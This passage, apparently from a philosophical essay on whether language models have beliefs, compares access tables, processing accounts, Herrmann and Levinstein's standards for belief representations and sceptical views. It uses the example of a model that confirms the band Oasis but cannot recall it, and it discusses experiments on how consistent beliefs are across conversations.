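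By the article's definition, a system has access to information, for a given purpose and under given conditions, if its behaviour depends on that information. In our example, the model must say "yes" when asked about the right band, and only then. A model that said "yes" about every band would be right about Oasis but wouldn't have access to the fact.

This approach avoids Bjerring and Tang's objection to access tables. Suppose a student can see that formula P implies Q, and that Q implies R, but not that P implies R. If she can see the first two facts under the same condition, they belong in the same row of her table. Since the credences in each row obey the laws of probability, that row also contains the fact that P implies R. The table then wrongly predicts that she can see this too. It's easier to explain her failure by supposing that she has time for one step of reasoning but not two.

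For our model, the explanation would be that checking a name takes less processing than finding one. If so, extra computation should narrow the gap without adding information about the concert. The evidence is mixed. Thinking helped models recover many facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, but more reasoning effort barely helped in Davidson and colleagues' tests.

Elga and Rayo could accept most of this, because they say access tables are neutral about the mechanism behind them. The approaches differ over information that doesn't guide behaviour under any condition. If an internal probe picked out the right answer but the model could neither produce nor confirm it, an access table would have no row for that information. A processing account could say that the model has the information but can't use it.

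The main weakness of the processing account is that it explains why information is out of reach but not when a system believes something. The article acknowledges that it has no general rule for this. It also works out the processing only in simple imaginary machines, not in any real mind. Where it ascribes beliefs, it bases them on behaviour, as Elga and Rayo do, so our model would probably still be a borderline case.

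### Stricter standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, wouldn't rely on either of the model's answers. They point out that the usual ways of checking people's beliefs don't work well on language models. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, for instance, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can examine and change everything inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some way the model marks claims as true or false, and set four requirements for treating it as belief.

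The marks should be *accurate* on topics where we expect the model to know the truth. They should be *coherent*, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup". They should be *uniform*, meaning that the same method of reading them works for cities, numbers and any other subject. And the model should *use* them to decide what to output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

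Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imagined model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers change its internal representation of the claim "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

The same kind of test could show whether answers to yes-no probes and open questions depend on the same belief. Researchers could take facts that a model both confirms and produces, change the marks, and see which answers change. If only the yes-no answers changed, the marks would guide the model's verdicts but not which names it produces. We could then learn little about what the model uses elsewhere from the fact that it confirms Oasis.

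Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects, is probably the hardest to meet. Without it, testers can't trust a method developed on known facts to work on anything else. As weak evidence against uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, in which the internal direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. A model might also keep track of the truth in different ways for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single way of representing them.

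It seems odd, though, that whether a model has beliefs should depend on how well we can read it. If researchers found a pattern in internal representations that had looked unrelated, the model would come closer to meeting the uniformity standard without having changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and say that they require uniformity to make the representation useful to us. Uniformity is therefore a poor standard for whether a model has beliefs, though a good one for when to rely on talk of them. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations.

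Behaviour may also reveal more than they expected. Smolin and Wilder worked out how models' decisions depended on their inferred degree of belief in two domains, then applied the same rule to a third. For the most capable models, the rule's predictions remained accurate even when the third domain also framed the decision in a new way. This is a kind of uniformity in behaviour, though only for unknowns with two possible values.

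### Nothing but habits

Some sceptics deny that language models have beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans for reproducing rather than for believing the truth, but we still track the truth in some areas because it helps. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Their reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, and they leave open whether any does.

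A sceptic can make the more modest claim that a model has one habit for answering yes-no probes and another for answering open questions, with no belief behind either. Our model looks like a good example. But *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, according to *dispositionalists*, believing something is having a suitable set of dispositions. On that view, habits of the right kind are beliefs. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which answering habits wouldn't provide. *AI Wellbeing* nevertheless concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents to have beliefs.

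Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's answers to one kind of request tell us a lot about its answers to another, which we wouldn't expect if the model had only separate habits. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other replies together. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still refuse to call the hidden number a belief, but such a sceptic would no longer disagree with them about what the models will do.

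None of this shows that a model's yes-no answers predict its answers to open-ended questions. A direct test would take each open-ended question, ask the model yes-no questions about many candidate answers, infer its degree of belief in each, and predict which name it will give when asked the open-ended question. A sceptic who thinks models answer the two kinds of question separately should expect these predictions to fail.

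### One model, many conversations

So far we have assumed that both answers come from the same believer. But testers normally ask the two questions in separate conversations, and the model may reason differently in each. Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs belong to the model as a whole or to an *instance* of it, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the passages. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the model's responses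 after different passages had a good deal in common.

Our model might therefore recall Oasis in one conversation and not in another because its reasoning differed by chance. To check this, a tester could have the model reason about the Boardwalk once, then ask each question in a separate continuation of that reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't mention Oasis or otherwise reveal the answer, a consistent difference between the replies would be better evidence that the form of the question matters.
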